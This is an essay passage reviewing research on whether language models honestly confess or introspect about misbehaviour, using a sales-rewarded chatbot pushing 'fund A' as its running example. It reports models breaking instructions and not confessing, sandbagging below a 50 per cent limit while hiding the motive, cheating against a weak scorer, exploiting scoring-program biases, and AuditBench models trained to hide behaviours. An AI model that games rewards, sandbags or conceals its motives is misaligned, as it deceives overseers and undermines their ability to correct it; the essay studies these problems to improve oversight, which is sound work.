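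Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just of those in which it broke its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake.

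Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect the method to work even with a scorer that can be fooled. Suppose a false confession would fool the scorer half the time. The model still does better by confessing honestly if the scorer accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This is likely, because a model that cheated can point to how it did so. In an experiment with a deliberately weak scorer, the model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

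This reasoning applies well to a liar, who knows the truth and has to make an effort to invent something else, but not to a rationaliser, to whom the false account comes most easily. The scorer usually can't correct a rationalising model either, because it can count the words in a sentence but has no independent evidence of why the model wrote it. If the scorer rewards explanations of motive that seem convincing, training could make the model better at rationalising.

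A follow-up result fits this concern. Barak and colleagues tested a newer version on several kinds of misbehaviour, and in most of them it became more likely to admit what it had done. The exception was a sandbagging test with the same 50 per cent limit as Singh and Kroiz's. Barak's team read the missed confessions and found that the model had mostly admitted to giving wrong answers but had left out its apparent motive, which was to stay below the limit.

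They also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. They point out that these tests concern influences, whereas they designed confessions to report wrongdoing. They also accept that a model might answer every question in the report honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

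### Causes that the model does not represent

This limit also applies to the chatbot that learned to sell fund A. Its confession would list the instructions it should have followed, which never included selling fund A. If nothing in the model represents the reward for sales as the cause of its recommendations, it has no information about that cause to disclose. It might still infer the cause from a record of its past recommendations, but so could an outsider with the same record.

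Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train models to report what they had learned. They implanted a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home, in each of hundreds of copies of a model. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own habit. Because they had implanted the habits, they could check whether the reports were right, whereas OpenAI's scorer usually can't check reports of motives.

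The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a test set of models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. A harder case was a model with 52 habits that exploited the biases of a scoring program. The model reported two of these habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported their shared aim, which was to get high scores. Similarly, an adviser might admit to quoting only good years and hurrying clients past the fees, but never mention his commission.

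This doesn't prove that the model had no representation of its aim. Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report one habit at a time, so it may never have learned to look for a common cause. The adapter's reports can also be false. On models that had not learned to sandbag, it produced claims of sandbagging in 15.8 per cent of responses, compared with 33 per cent for two models that had.

A model may also fail to report something it represents. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes adding a "pain" state to a model's activations. The state changed the model's behavior, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But when asked about the state, the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error,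 so confession training might help with causes that a model represents but doesn't normally report.

A model may take longer to learn to report its decisions than to make them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models in training learned to make decisions well before they could describe them faithfully, and that the ability to describe them then appeared quite suddenly. A developer who tested a model's self-reports too early could wrongly conclude that it would never be able to explain its decisions.

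A model can also give an accurate report without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one version, simple probes given only the input did at least as well as the models. A correct guess may be enough for a firm that wants to know why its chatbot favours fund A, but guessing from the visible evidence is likely to fail when the real cause is one that nobody would guess.

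Even if the chatbot confessed perfectly, it would still recommend fund A. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change the model's behaviour. To change the recommendations, the firm has to stop rewarding sales of fund A and retrain the chatbot, just as it would have to stop paying the adviser's commission. The retrained chatbot may keep some of its old preference, so the firm would also have to test it on new funds.
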